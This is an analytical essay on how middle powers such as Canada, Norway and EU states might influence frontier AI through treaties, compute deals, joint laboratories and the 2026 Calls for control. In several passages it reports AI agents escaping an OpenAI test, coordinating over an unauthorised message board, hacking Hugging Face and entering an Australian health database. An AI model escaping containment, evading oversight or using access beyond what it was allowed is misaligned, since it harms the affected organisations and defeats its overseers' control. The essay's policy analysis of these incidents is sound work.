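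Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, who supports the plan and posted it online, wrote in another discussion that a single G20 country could once have made a ban its priority, but that he now found this kind of leadership hard to imagine. Canada hasn't proposed a ban, and its government instead plans to expand the use of AI.

### MIRI's plan for a US–China council

In November 2025, MIRI published its draft treaty, written by Scher and colleagues. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues argue that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also argue that if both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, it might take a couple of years for the next country to catch up. But once the two agreed, they think, the treaty could attract nearly every other state,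 and the two could use sanctions on the rest.

Verification is the most developed part of the draft. Inspectors would have continuing access to large groups of AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by tracing sales and power consumption. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, because such methods allow developers to build stronger models with the same chips. Interviews and whistleblowers would help check that researchers complied.

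According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, this plan would also allow countries to carry out narrow cyber or military operations against a site where someone was developing superintelligence, if other methods had failed. The threat of force would be much more credible coming from the United States and China than from Canada and Japan. Unlike the strategy that Leicht criticised, the draft has a procedure for orderly withdrawal.

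The treaty would be hard to bring about. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist, and they ask the United States to give up its lead in AI. In a separate article, MIRI answers that rivals have worked together against a common threat before, as China's Nationalists and Communists did when they suspended their civil war to fight Japan. But they were responding to an invasion that nobody could deny, while governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible, let alone how dangerous it would be.

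Middle powers would have a smaller role in MIRI's plan than in the coalition's. The council could later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", which describes the Netherlands or Taiwan better than Canada. The others would mostly carry out decisions made by the United States and China. That would be a poor result for a country that wanted independence, but a country that mainly feared superintelligence might gladly accept it. The coalition could lead to MIRI's plan, since it aims to push the superpowers into a similar verification framework.

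Either way, governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a key difficulty, because it is unclear whether countries could verify such an agreement or would accept the monitoring it required. Plans for international control of atomic energy ran into similar obstacles in the 1940s. The paper recommends a far smaller first step, bringing Chinese experts into the existing international forums on AI safety. China is not a member of the testing network that Britain coordinates.

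## Proposals to buy access to frontier models or build one together

Most middle powers lack the leverage to enforce a treaty with trade penalties. Several writers think these countries should first become more important to the AI industry, because nobody is likely to listen to their safety demands until then. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, sets out a two-stage plan in which middle powers would keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI improves, then use it to demand limits on what the most powerful systems may do.

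Middle powers could gain influence by hosting data centres for American developers, by building their own frontier model, or by getting more benefit from foreign models than other countries do.

### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he would try "compute for access" first. The deal would work roughly like this:

1. A country offers an AI developer a site and power for a large data centre. Leicht thinks a gigawatt, ready within one to two years, would be a good basis for a deal. His benchmark for a project of that size is 18 to 24 months, so the host has to be quick.
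2. The developer uses the data centre mainly for inference, which means running finished models for customers. The leading developers are short of compute for this.
3. In return, the developer promises in writing to sell the same models in the host country as in the United States.
4. If Washington later restricts exports, the developer would have to break its contract. That gives the developer and its chip supplier a reason to lobby for an exemption.

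Leicht would rather countries made these deals with companies than with the US government. Companies need the compute more urgently, and some may want to spread their data centres across countries in case Americans turn against them. Talks with Washington tend to spread to other subjects. Britain and the United States agreed a Technology Prosperity Deal that was partly about data centres, and in December 2025 the Americans brought food safety standards into the negotiations. OpenAI then backed out of its part, citing copyright rules and energy prices. OpenAI also dropped some of its plans for a data centre in Norway, and Microsoft took them over. The United Arab Emirates had too much trouble getting permission to import American chips to ask for anything more. When Leicht spoke, in mid-2026, none of these deals included guaranteed access to models.

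These cases support his distrust of Washington, but in two of them a company rather than the government changed its mind. A host country would need penalties in the contract, or it could end up with a half-built data centre and no guarantee. The contract also couldn't have kept Fable 5 available in June, since Anthropic obeyed the export order within hours. At best it might have brought the host country an earlier exemption. Leicht accepts that it would do less for restricted models such as Mythos.

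Few countries can offer what he describes. Canada's target of 850 megawatts under its own control by 2030 is both smaller and slower.

Equal access to a model does not by itself make the model safer. A host country that demanded outside testing as well as access might lose the data centre to a country that demanded only access. Several host countries could avoid this by agreeing on a standard contract that required testing, so trading compute for access would work better for a coalition than for one country.

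### A frontier model for $500 billion

In *The Moonshot*, an essay written just after the June export order, Leicht estimates that it would cost middle powers roughly $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model together. He warns that his figures for chips and data centres "might be off by a lot", but thinks they are of the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced NVIDIA chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
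| Payments and subsidies to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Compute to use until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying about half of the middle powers' AI sector | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

More than half of the money is for compute. Besides the final training run, a developer needs compute for experiments, for refining the model after its initial training, and for the AI agents that now write much of its code. Leicht points out that Chinese developers' reports of final training runs costing only a few million dollars leave out most of this work. His project would need five to six gigawatts of power.

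The staff budget is high because the project couldn't offer shares that might soon be worth a fortune. It would have to pay in cash and compensate new employees for the shares they gave up by leaving American companies. Leicht budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but that pay comes to less than $5 billion over four years. The discrepancy may be a mistake, but it makes little difference to the project's total budget.

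No country could pay for this alone. Leicht's ideal group includes the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join now, because each still hopes to get what it needs directly from the United States. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia. The table divides $500 billion among the members in proportion to their output, using the IMF's forecasts for 2025.

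| Member | Share if all six join | Share if only three join |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $299 billion | $419 billion |
| Japan | $61 billion | – |
| Britain | $56 billion | – |
| Canada | $32 billion | $45 billion |
| South Korea | $26 billion | – |
| Australia | $26 billion | $36 billion |

The six would each pay about 0.35 percent of their annual output for four years, and the three about 0.5 percent. Rich countries can afford that, and most of them spend several times as much on defence, but it is far more than any of them has offered. Canada's share of $45 billion would be more than twenty times what Ottawa has committed to compute. Germany would pay about $99 billion of the EU's share.

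Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the price, because chips would be scarcer and the American developers further ahead. Six months have now passed, so by his estimate the project would cost at least $600 billion today, and Canada's share in the smaller group would be $54 billion.

Members would pay at the start and could not withdraw their money, so that Washington couldn't easily tempt them away one at a time. The project would look like an American AI company, with a few exceptional founders and broad freedom in research. Each government would appoint a senior politician as its "czar" to deal with the company. Leicht expects a rudimentary model a few months behind the frontier soon after the first data centres open, and perhaps a true frontier model within two years of the launch.

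The project would depend on the United States for chips and, at first, for coding agents. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" in response. If Washington blocked chip sales, members would withhold things the American industry needs, such as ASML's machines or, if South Korea joined, memory chips. He thinks this is more likely to work than most such threats because it demands little. The Americans would only have to keep selling chips to a project that many of them wouldn't take seriously, and NVIDIA would argue for the sales.

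He admits that this would use up much of the coalition's leverage, which is a serious drawback for anyone who supports the project for the sake of safety. A government that has tried to buy chips by threatening to stop ASML's exports can't easily make the same threat again to get a dangerous model tested.

Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen, and he still prefers trading compute for access unless Washington blocks it. *The Future's Not Set* calls his essay the best thing written on the subject, but warns that it could become an argument for doing nothing.

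### Why a cheaper model may not be enough

Others have proposed projects at about a tenth of the price. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimates in *Building CERN for AI* that a joint laboratory modelled on Europe's particle physics centre would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. Jakob Uszkoreit, a German AI researcher, wants €50 billion for a European AI, most urgently for data centres that are available quickly (*KI-Pionier Uszkoreit will europäische KI bauen* (2026)).

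A smaller budget might produce a "fast follower", a developer that stays some months behind the frontier. Leicht thinks this would be useless for the problem his project is meant to solve. If the United States keeps selling its best models abroad, other countries can buy them for much less than it costs to build a worse one. If it stops, and those models give their owners a decisive economic or military lead, a model from six months ago won't let other countries catch up.

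Followers would also find it harder to keep up once the leaders kept their best models secret. Followers learn from using the leading models, and some train their own models on the leaders' outputs, a technique called distillation. Both require access to the leading models. Meanwhile, the leaders' own coding agents would speed up their research and widen the gap.

The argument is convincing for the two extremes, but many cases fall between them. Washington might cut off access for a few weeks, or restrict only some models. In June, customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's older models, but a future order could cover those too. A model the coalition controlled would then keep hospitals and tax offices running, even if it was a year out of date. Leicht accepts that follower models are useful for work that doesn't need the frontier, and he would support private companies that want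 to build them. He objects to governments treating them as a substitute for a frontier model.

### Concentrating on adoption

The cheapest strategy is to let others build frontier models. Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern, guest contributors to RUSI, argue in *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* that Britain and Canada won't win a contest to build ever larger models but could win one to use them. They say a model close to the best is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping, and that a company gains more by fitting it properly into its work than by waiting for a slightly better one. They make an exception for military uses, where being milliseconds faster than an enemy may matter.

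One proposal is for Britain and Canada to sign a partnership on AI deployment and later open it to allies in Europe and Asia. It would include a joint fund for defence AI, shared testing grounds and war games, and easier movement of specialists between the two countries. Two other parts relate more directly to safety. The countries would buy AI together under common standards, and their safety institutes would jointly evaluate products. Like Japan's purchasing guideline, joint buying would affect only companies that wanted the contracts.

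Leicht and Ball broadly agree, but Brookings is more selective. China is already strong in robotics and industrial automation, so Brookings advises middle powers to concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where security and legal control matter more than cost.

It is less clear that adoption gives a country a say over frontier models. Forethought argues that it does, because a developer loses more money by cutting off a country that buys a lot. But the country also comes to depend on the developer. If Canada's hospitals and banks all ran on one American model and the developer cut them off, it would lose revenue, but Canada would have trouble treating patients. Adoption gives a country more bargaining power only if the country can switch to another supplier.

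### Forethought's other sources of leverage

Forethought expects superintelligence to come from American companies and imagines a United States that produces 99 percent of the world's output. It advises middle powers against trying to build their own frontier model because catching up seems too hard. Instead, it recommends that they make themselves useful to the United States in its rivalry with China and insist on continued access to frontier AI in return.

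Access to frontier models might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. AI has to be combined with factories, workers, expert knowledge and trusted brands to create much value, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI developers compete on price, they may capture only a small part of the gains. Middle powers could strengthen their position by building more factories, robots, batteries and chips.

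Middle powers could also buy large stakes in American AI companies once those companies go public, in return for guaranteed access. If the United States still refused, Forethought proposes that they turn to China and ultimately threaten to sell it their chips and chip-making equipment. At a later stage, they could demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke a deal. Nuclear-armed countries would keep the ability to strike back after an attack.

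Much of this is hard to reconcile with safety. A threat to equip China's AI industry might get Britain better access to American models, but carrying it out would speed up China's side of the AI race. Britain would also find it difficult to be both America's indispensable ally and a country that might side with China.

The demands in the second stage are closer to what a safety coalition would want. If the United States seemed on course to dominate the world, middle powers would ask it to slow down or pause, and to design superintelligence to refuse any order to attack other countries or override their sovereignty. Forethought acknowledges that a promise to design it this way would be binding only if the US government could not retrain the system, switch it off or replace it with one that obeys, which means permanently handing military power to an AI. Washington would be unlikely to agree,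 and a safety advocate might be just as alarmed.

Forethought also wants governments to make some more modest requests now, including military AI that obeys international law and openness about the instructions that govern AI systems inside the US government. It thinks middle powers should press for these early because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

### What European governments have begun

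On 2 December 2026, European leaders launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. According to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office, the founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. They plan an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for private investors and needs too much compute for universities. They also want the laboratory to keep AI researchers in Europe and produce new companies. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

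EFAI will begin with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, among them AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, part of the German retail group that owns Lidl. The governments also plan to provide 100 million hours of computing on AI chips each year for five years. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running without a break:

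$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{8{,}760} \approx 11{,}400.$$

Leicht's project would have about 3 million chips, more than 260 times as many, and roughly 400 times the starting money.

EFAI's compute would still be significant. An NVIDIA H100 chip can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice. If EFAI had these chips and used a full year's hours on one model, it could perform about $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations, slightly more than California's threshold for a frontier model. The hours will probably be spread over several public supercomputers and many experiments, however. EFAI could train a respectable model, but it couldn't keep up with companies that train several such models a year.

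EFAI's founders say they want to go "beyond large language models", which may be sensible given their budget. Leicht thinks such projects are unlikely to succeed, because a company with far more compute would probably find any better method first. Canadian research on deep learning is a counterexample, but it mainly enriched American companies, and EFAI's open results could do the same.

EFAI probably grew out of an earlier plan. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes a non-profit laboratory that France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that the laboratory's funding, location and leadership were still undecided. If EFAI is the same project, it took most of a year longer than planned, and "Frontier" in its name became "Future".

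Other European projects are under way at the same time:

- The EU invited bids in July for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres. The plan is worth €30 billion, but only about €1 billion was committed and the chips will be American, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.
- The Commission plans an open model called EUROPA that works in all 24 official EU languages (The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* (2026)).
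- Germany started a €125 million programme in May to help create frontier laboratories in Europe (TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026)).
- In October, Germany also announced a partnership with NVIDIA, reportedly worth hundreds of millions of euros. Researchers quoted by Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, thought it sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software.

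Brookings doubts that scattered national projects in the low billions will change much. EFAI brings seven countries together, but it is also in the low billions. According to the Oxford Martin School blueprint, the United States has nearly fourteen times as much AI compute as the other six G7 countries put together, which makes the need for combined effort plain. In September, a group of European economists, politicians and AI experts warned that the EU could become irrevocably dependent on "a handful of foreign governments and individuals" and said it had to act before the end of the year (trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026)). EFAI met that deadline, but fell well short of the scale the group had in mind.

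### Another developer in the race

Many people who worry about advanced AI don't want another frontier developer, because a third contender could make American and Chinese companies hurry and test less. Forethought lists this among the drawbacks of stronger middle powers, along with a greater risk of war and more difficulty controlling biological weapons. It adds that governments that start to take superintelligence seriously may bring it forward by investing in it.

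Publishing the coalition's model for anyone to download would carry a further risk. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that if an open model were four months behind the frontier, American defenders would have four months to protect themselves against each new dangerous ability before terrorists had it too.

Supporters of a joint model reply that states without a stake in frontier AI don't get a say in it. Middle powers with some influence could press the United States and China to slow down, as Forethought hopes, and the world would not depend on a single country's political system staying healthy. A coalition with its own frontier laboratory could also offer in negotiations to pause if the others did, which Carney can't do today. Leicht adds that a publicly funded developer would be under less pressure to sell addictive products or replace workers quickly.

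Events in 2026 support only part of this reply. Neither Britain nor the EU needed a frontier developer to gain influence. Britain's institute gained it by testing models well, even though the British government had no model of its own, and the EU can fine developers because its market is large. But Britain lost its early access for 17 days at Washington's request, so influence that depends on American goodwill is fragile.

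A stake in the industry can also change what a government wants. France and Germany tried to weaken the AI Act partly to protect companies much smaller than the proposed laboratory. Governments that had put $500 billion into a frontier model would be under strong pressure to release it on time. Leicht's rule that members can't get their money back would add to that pressure by discouraging them from stopping the project for any reason, including bad results on a safety test. His czars would pass on governments' concerns about safety, but he wants them kept well away from the technical work.

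Members could reduce these problems by agreeing on safety terms before they paid. They could have an outside institute test each model, let the institute delay releases, and decide in advance which test results would stop the project. These terms would slow a laboratory that was already behind. But if the coalition would not accept delays at its own laboratory, it would have a weak case for demanding them from Anthropic or OpenAI.

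EFAI is too small to add much to the race as a competitor, but its commitment to open science matters more. If its researchers published a much better way to train AI, the American and Chinese companies that have the most compute could use it first. The founders could publish their work on testing and safety and withhold methods that mainly make models more powerful, but this would sacrifice some of the openness they have promised.

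## The September 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a short statement calling for stronger control of the most capable AI models. Carney signed it, as did leaders or ministers of seventeen other countries and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The Call is not binding, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

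### Warnings from the AI companies

Støre had been in touch with foreign leaders since at least the week before. He told a Norwegian news agency that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). He was referring to recent warnings from Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who head the largest American AI companies. More than a thousand AI workers in the United States had also signed an appeal to slow down, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

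The comparison with arms companies also shows Støre's difficulty. Norway can stop a Norwegian arms maker from exporting, but none of these AI companies is Norwegian.

The signatories also pointed to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. They named no company, but in the best-known case, AI agents escaped during an OpenAI test in July and hacked Hugging Face. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the case as the General Assembly opened. The agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

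The Call doesn't ask for a pause. Stubb said people could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he thought cooperation was best (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). Støre came a little closer to asking for a speed limit when he said development must proceed at a pace that lets people keep control.

### Testing before release

The leaders make three requests in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They first ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.

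The leaders asked companies for "mandatory" testing, which is odd because a developer can only set its own policy. Obliging every developer to test takes a law, and the leaders didn't promise to pass one. On a strict reading, they asked companies for little more than stronger versions of the safety frameworks that many already publish. On a more generous reading, they accepted that testing should be compulsory and left each government to work out how, which would still require most of them to change their laws. The request von der Leyen signed goes further than the EU's AI Act, which her staff enforce and which doesn't require an outside tester.

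The leaders also left out most of what a developer would need to know to comply:

- They don't define a frontier model, by computing power or in any other way.
- They don't say who decides whether an evaluator is qualified.
- They don't explain how much access is enough. An evaluator who can only send prompts to the finished product will learn much less than one who can also test the model with its safeguards removed.
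- They name no result that should stop a release.

The timing is another weakness. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only before release might not have prevented it. Lawyers similarly doubt whether the AI Act covers the incident. A stronger request would have covered how developers contain their models during training and testing.

### Common standards and incident reports

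The second request is that governments and regional organisations, in practice mainly the EU, coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

The signatories could start sharing what they know with each other without Washington's permission, but most of them know little. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed legally requires developers to report serious incidents. Governments would first need national reporting laws, or at least firm agreements with the companies, to have reports to share.

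Two days after the Call appeared, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, one of its signatories, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia had learned of this only months after it happened, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). A reporting duty with a short deadline would have helped Australia, and a shared system could have warned Canada or Kenya to check their own databases. But the Call sets no deadline and does not define a "serious" incident. It also leaves open whether companies or governments would file the reports, and whether the reports could be confidential.

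The promise of expertise for every region matters most to signatories such as Kenya and South Africa, which have less capacity to test models themselves. Nobody offered money for it. The existing network of testing institutes, which already includes Kenya, could provide some of that expertise.

### The proposed institution

In their third request, the leaders ask UN members to start from existing bodies and agreements and to "explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when "capability thresholds are crossed".

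This is the most ambitious part of the Call, and the signatories worded it very cautiously. A government can explore an idea for years without breaking its commitment. Stubb sounded more definite in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), where he encouraged UN members to act so that the world would have bodies capable of doing these things. The Norwegian summary that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reproduce makes the institution sound stronger still, with the power to summon states that cross the limits. The English text doesn't go that far. If a company crossed a threshold, the institution would call states together to discuss it, without necessarily accusing any of them.

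For this to work, the members would first have to agree on four things the leaders left unsettled: which abilities are dangerous, how to measure each one, who would get enough access to a new model to run the tests, and what a meeting could do about the results.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. If completing that attack had been the threshold, for example, Claude Mythos Preview would have crossed it in April 2026, and the institution would have called a meeting. But the institution could have relied on the British result only because Anthropic had chosen to let the AI Security Institute test the model. The states at the meeting could have shared advice on cyber defence, but they couldn't have restricted the model without help from Anthropic or the US government.

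"Enable verification" could likewise mean either publishing methods for checking a developer's claims, which a small technical staff could do, or sending inspectors into data centres. Inspections would be closer to arms control and would need the consent of the United States and China, because most of the relevant data centres are there.

Carney was already promoting a body for "technology stability". Solomon said that same week that it would evaluate models before release. The signatories didn't say whether this body would be the institution they were calling for. A UN institution could include every country, but the countries with the most to lose from strict rules would help write them. A board modelled on the Financial Stability Board could be smaller and faster, though Kenya and Moldova might well have no seat.

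### The signatories

The published list contains these twenty countries, as well as the European Commission:

- **Nordic and Baltic countries:** Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia and Latvia
- **Other European countries and Turkey:** Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Moldova and Turkey
- **Asia and the Gulf:** Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
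- **Elsewhere:** Canada and Australia.

The Call launched with 22 signatories from twenty countries, since two are from Finland and von der Leyen doesn't represent a country. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that campaigns on AI risk, counted 22 countries. Both probably counted signatories rather than countries. A late signatory could also explain Stanciuc's figure, although everyone she mentions is on the original list. The founders left the Call open for other leaders to endorse, so the number of countries may have grown since.

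According to IMF and UN figures for 2025, the twenty countries produce about $18 trillion of output, or 15 percent of the world's total, and have just under 500 million people, or 6 percent of the world's population. Even if all of them wanted to join the proposed treaty against superintelligence, they would meet neither of its thresholds. Their combined market is still big enough to interest any developer, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, which builds chip-making machines. The Call doesn't mention using either as leverage.

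The group includes the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Kazakhstan, which are not democracies, so it is broader than the alliance of democracies that Carney described at Davos. An AI agent that breaks into a database is a problem for any government, democratic or not. The broad membership also makes it harder for Washington to dismiss the Call as a European project. However, the members have little in common besides concern about frontier AI, and they may struggle to agree on anything more detailed than the Call.

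Canada's role in the Call was to sign it. Norway and Finland started it, and Støre made at least some of the phone calls. If leadership means bringing other governments together, Norway and Finland, with about eleven million people combined, showed more of it here than Canada did.

### The countries that stayed out

Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed by 22 September. South Korea had not signed either. The reason is clear only for the United States. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), Trump told the General Assembly that week that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

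Britain's absence is more surprising, given its work on testing. Stanciuc reports no explanation, but notes that Burnham had just said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency. Burnham may have thought a broker should not sign a text the United States was bound to reject. If he was also trying to protect Britain's relationship with Washington, not signing didn't help much. Three days after the launch, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute.

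France supported much the same ideas at the Security Council two days later, so its absence was probably not about the call's content. The other countries' reasons are harder to guess. Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their security and want access to its models, but Germany, the Netherlands and the Commission had joined the American-led Pax Silica in June and still signed. South Korea already has a binding law on powerful models, which Canada lacks. India sees itself as a future great power and may not want to join a group of middle powers.

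These gaps weaken the Call in the areas where middle powers are otherwise strongest. Only five of the ten members of the international testing network signed: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The country with the best testers did not sign. Neither did South Korea, which makes high-bandwidth memory, or Japan, which makes much of the world's chip-making equipment.

### The Security Council meeting

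France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September and used it to call a high-level meeting on AI on the 23rd, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to get.

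Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, named catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and loss of control as threats. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he proposed a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

Altman said companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other of new weaknesses.

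Amodei offered the most structured plan, suggesting that countries start with narrow agreements all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would also need ways to assess frontier models and verify that others were keeping their commitments. He also wanted global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying states of incidents that matter to global security.

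These proposals overlap substantially with the Call, especially on incidents. That is encouraging, because the companies have most of the information governments need. Cooperating on incidents is also less of a burden for developers than letting an international body delay a release, a power that neither Altman nor Amodei offered in the remarks Xinhua reported. Under Altman's principle, the company would judge whether its own evidence is strong enough, unless someone else can check it.

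Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, wanted companies to be required to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did, so that outsiders could learn from attacks like the one on his company. A full trace would be more useful to a tester than a developer's summary, but criminals might also learn from it how the attack worked.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States, warning that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), he also said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. The Call doesn't ask for a pause, but his objection to global governance clearly applies to an institution that sets standards and verifies compliance.

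China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued for more cooperation, warned against "digital hegemony" by major powers and called AI a shared asset for humanity. China also asked that technology companies accept public regulation and oversight. This sounds much closer to the Call than the American position does, but supporting oversight in general is easy, and Fu's complaint about hegemony was mostly aimed at the United States. Letting foreign evaluators test China's leading models before release would be stronger evidence of its support for oversight. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot had been expected to brief the Council (Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*), but 尚 and 谭 list only Bengio and the three heads of American companies as invited speakers.

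Russia said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue must rest on consensus. Under a consensus rule, one government could block the proposed institution. The UN talks on landmines stalled this way before Canada moved them elsewhere. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took a view close to the signatories', saying countries would get the full benefits of AI only with regulation.

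### Demands for stronger action

Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the week's appeals "inspiring" but wanted measures that governments could enforce at once. He listed four:

1. A licence before a company develops a powerful system and another before it releases one, with proof that the system is safe and controllable.
2. Legal liability for AI companies, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm.
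3. A halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.
4. Exclusion from the market for companies that don't meet basic safety requirements.

Aguirre addressed these to every country individually, so none would have to wait for a UN institution, which is an advantage over the Call. But Norway can't license or halt research in California, and excluding a product would put real pressure on a developer only if many of the signatories did it together. Four days later, the institute answered the Call directly with a statement urging pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

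Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, made only a modest case for the Call. When a radio interviewer asked what such an appeal would change, he replied that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool they had, because a few companies in a few countries control frontier research.

### Norway's next steps

Micaelsen has since announced that frontier AI safety will be Norway's main priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026)). Six of the eight countries in that region signed the Call, so it is a sensible place to try out a shared system for reporting incidents. Sweden and Lithuania, which didn't sign, could join the system without endorsing the rest of the Call.

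On 12 November, three days after the governments behind the Paris Call cited the September text in their own declaration, Micaelsen signed a statement of intent with Narayan, the British AI minister. The two countries plan to explore closer work between the British institute and AI Norway on testing and evaluation, and to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other internationally, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement creates no legal obligations and doesn't mention a new institution, but it gives Norway a way to bring the idea to Britain before Britain takes over the G20 presidency. In the G20, Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to it.

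The United States and China may prefer to deal with each other. The Center on International Cooperation notes that they reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around the time of the General Assembly. The deal could reduce the risk that either country mistakes an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other. But Australia, whose database an American agent had entered, would still need its own arrangement with OpenAI or the US government to hear about the next incident in time.

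## The November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November 2026, seven weeks after Norway and Finland published their Call, six governments, ten AI companies and four civil society groups signed a declaration on frontier AI. They promised to develop a common way of evaluating models, to accept oversight by national authorities and to warn each other of serious incidents. Governments had only asked developers to do more in September, but in Paris OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made promises of their own. None of those promises is enforceable or has a deadline.

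### Who signed

Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that about fifty people took part, many by video. They included Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States did not sign.

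The list that the Prime Minister of Canada published that day has three groups:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.
- **Civil society:** Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French institute of international relations.

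Most of these companies don't train frontier models. Black Forest Labs, for example, makes image generators and Synthesia makes video avatars, so they have to change little to keep promises about frontier models. Canada had three names on the list (a government, a company and a research group), more than any of the other five countries except France.

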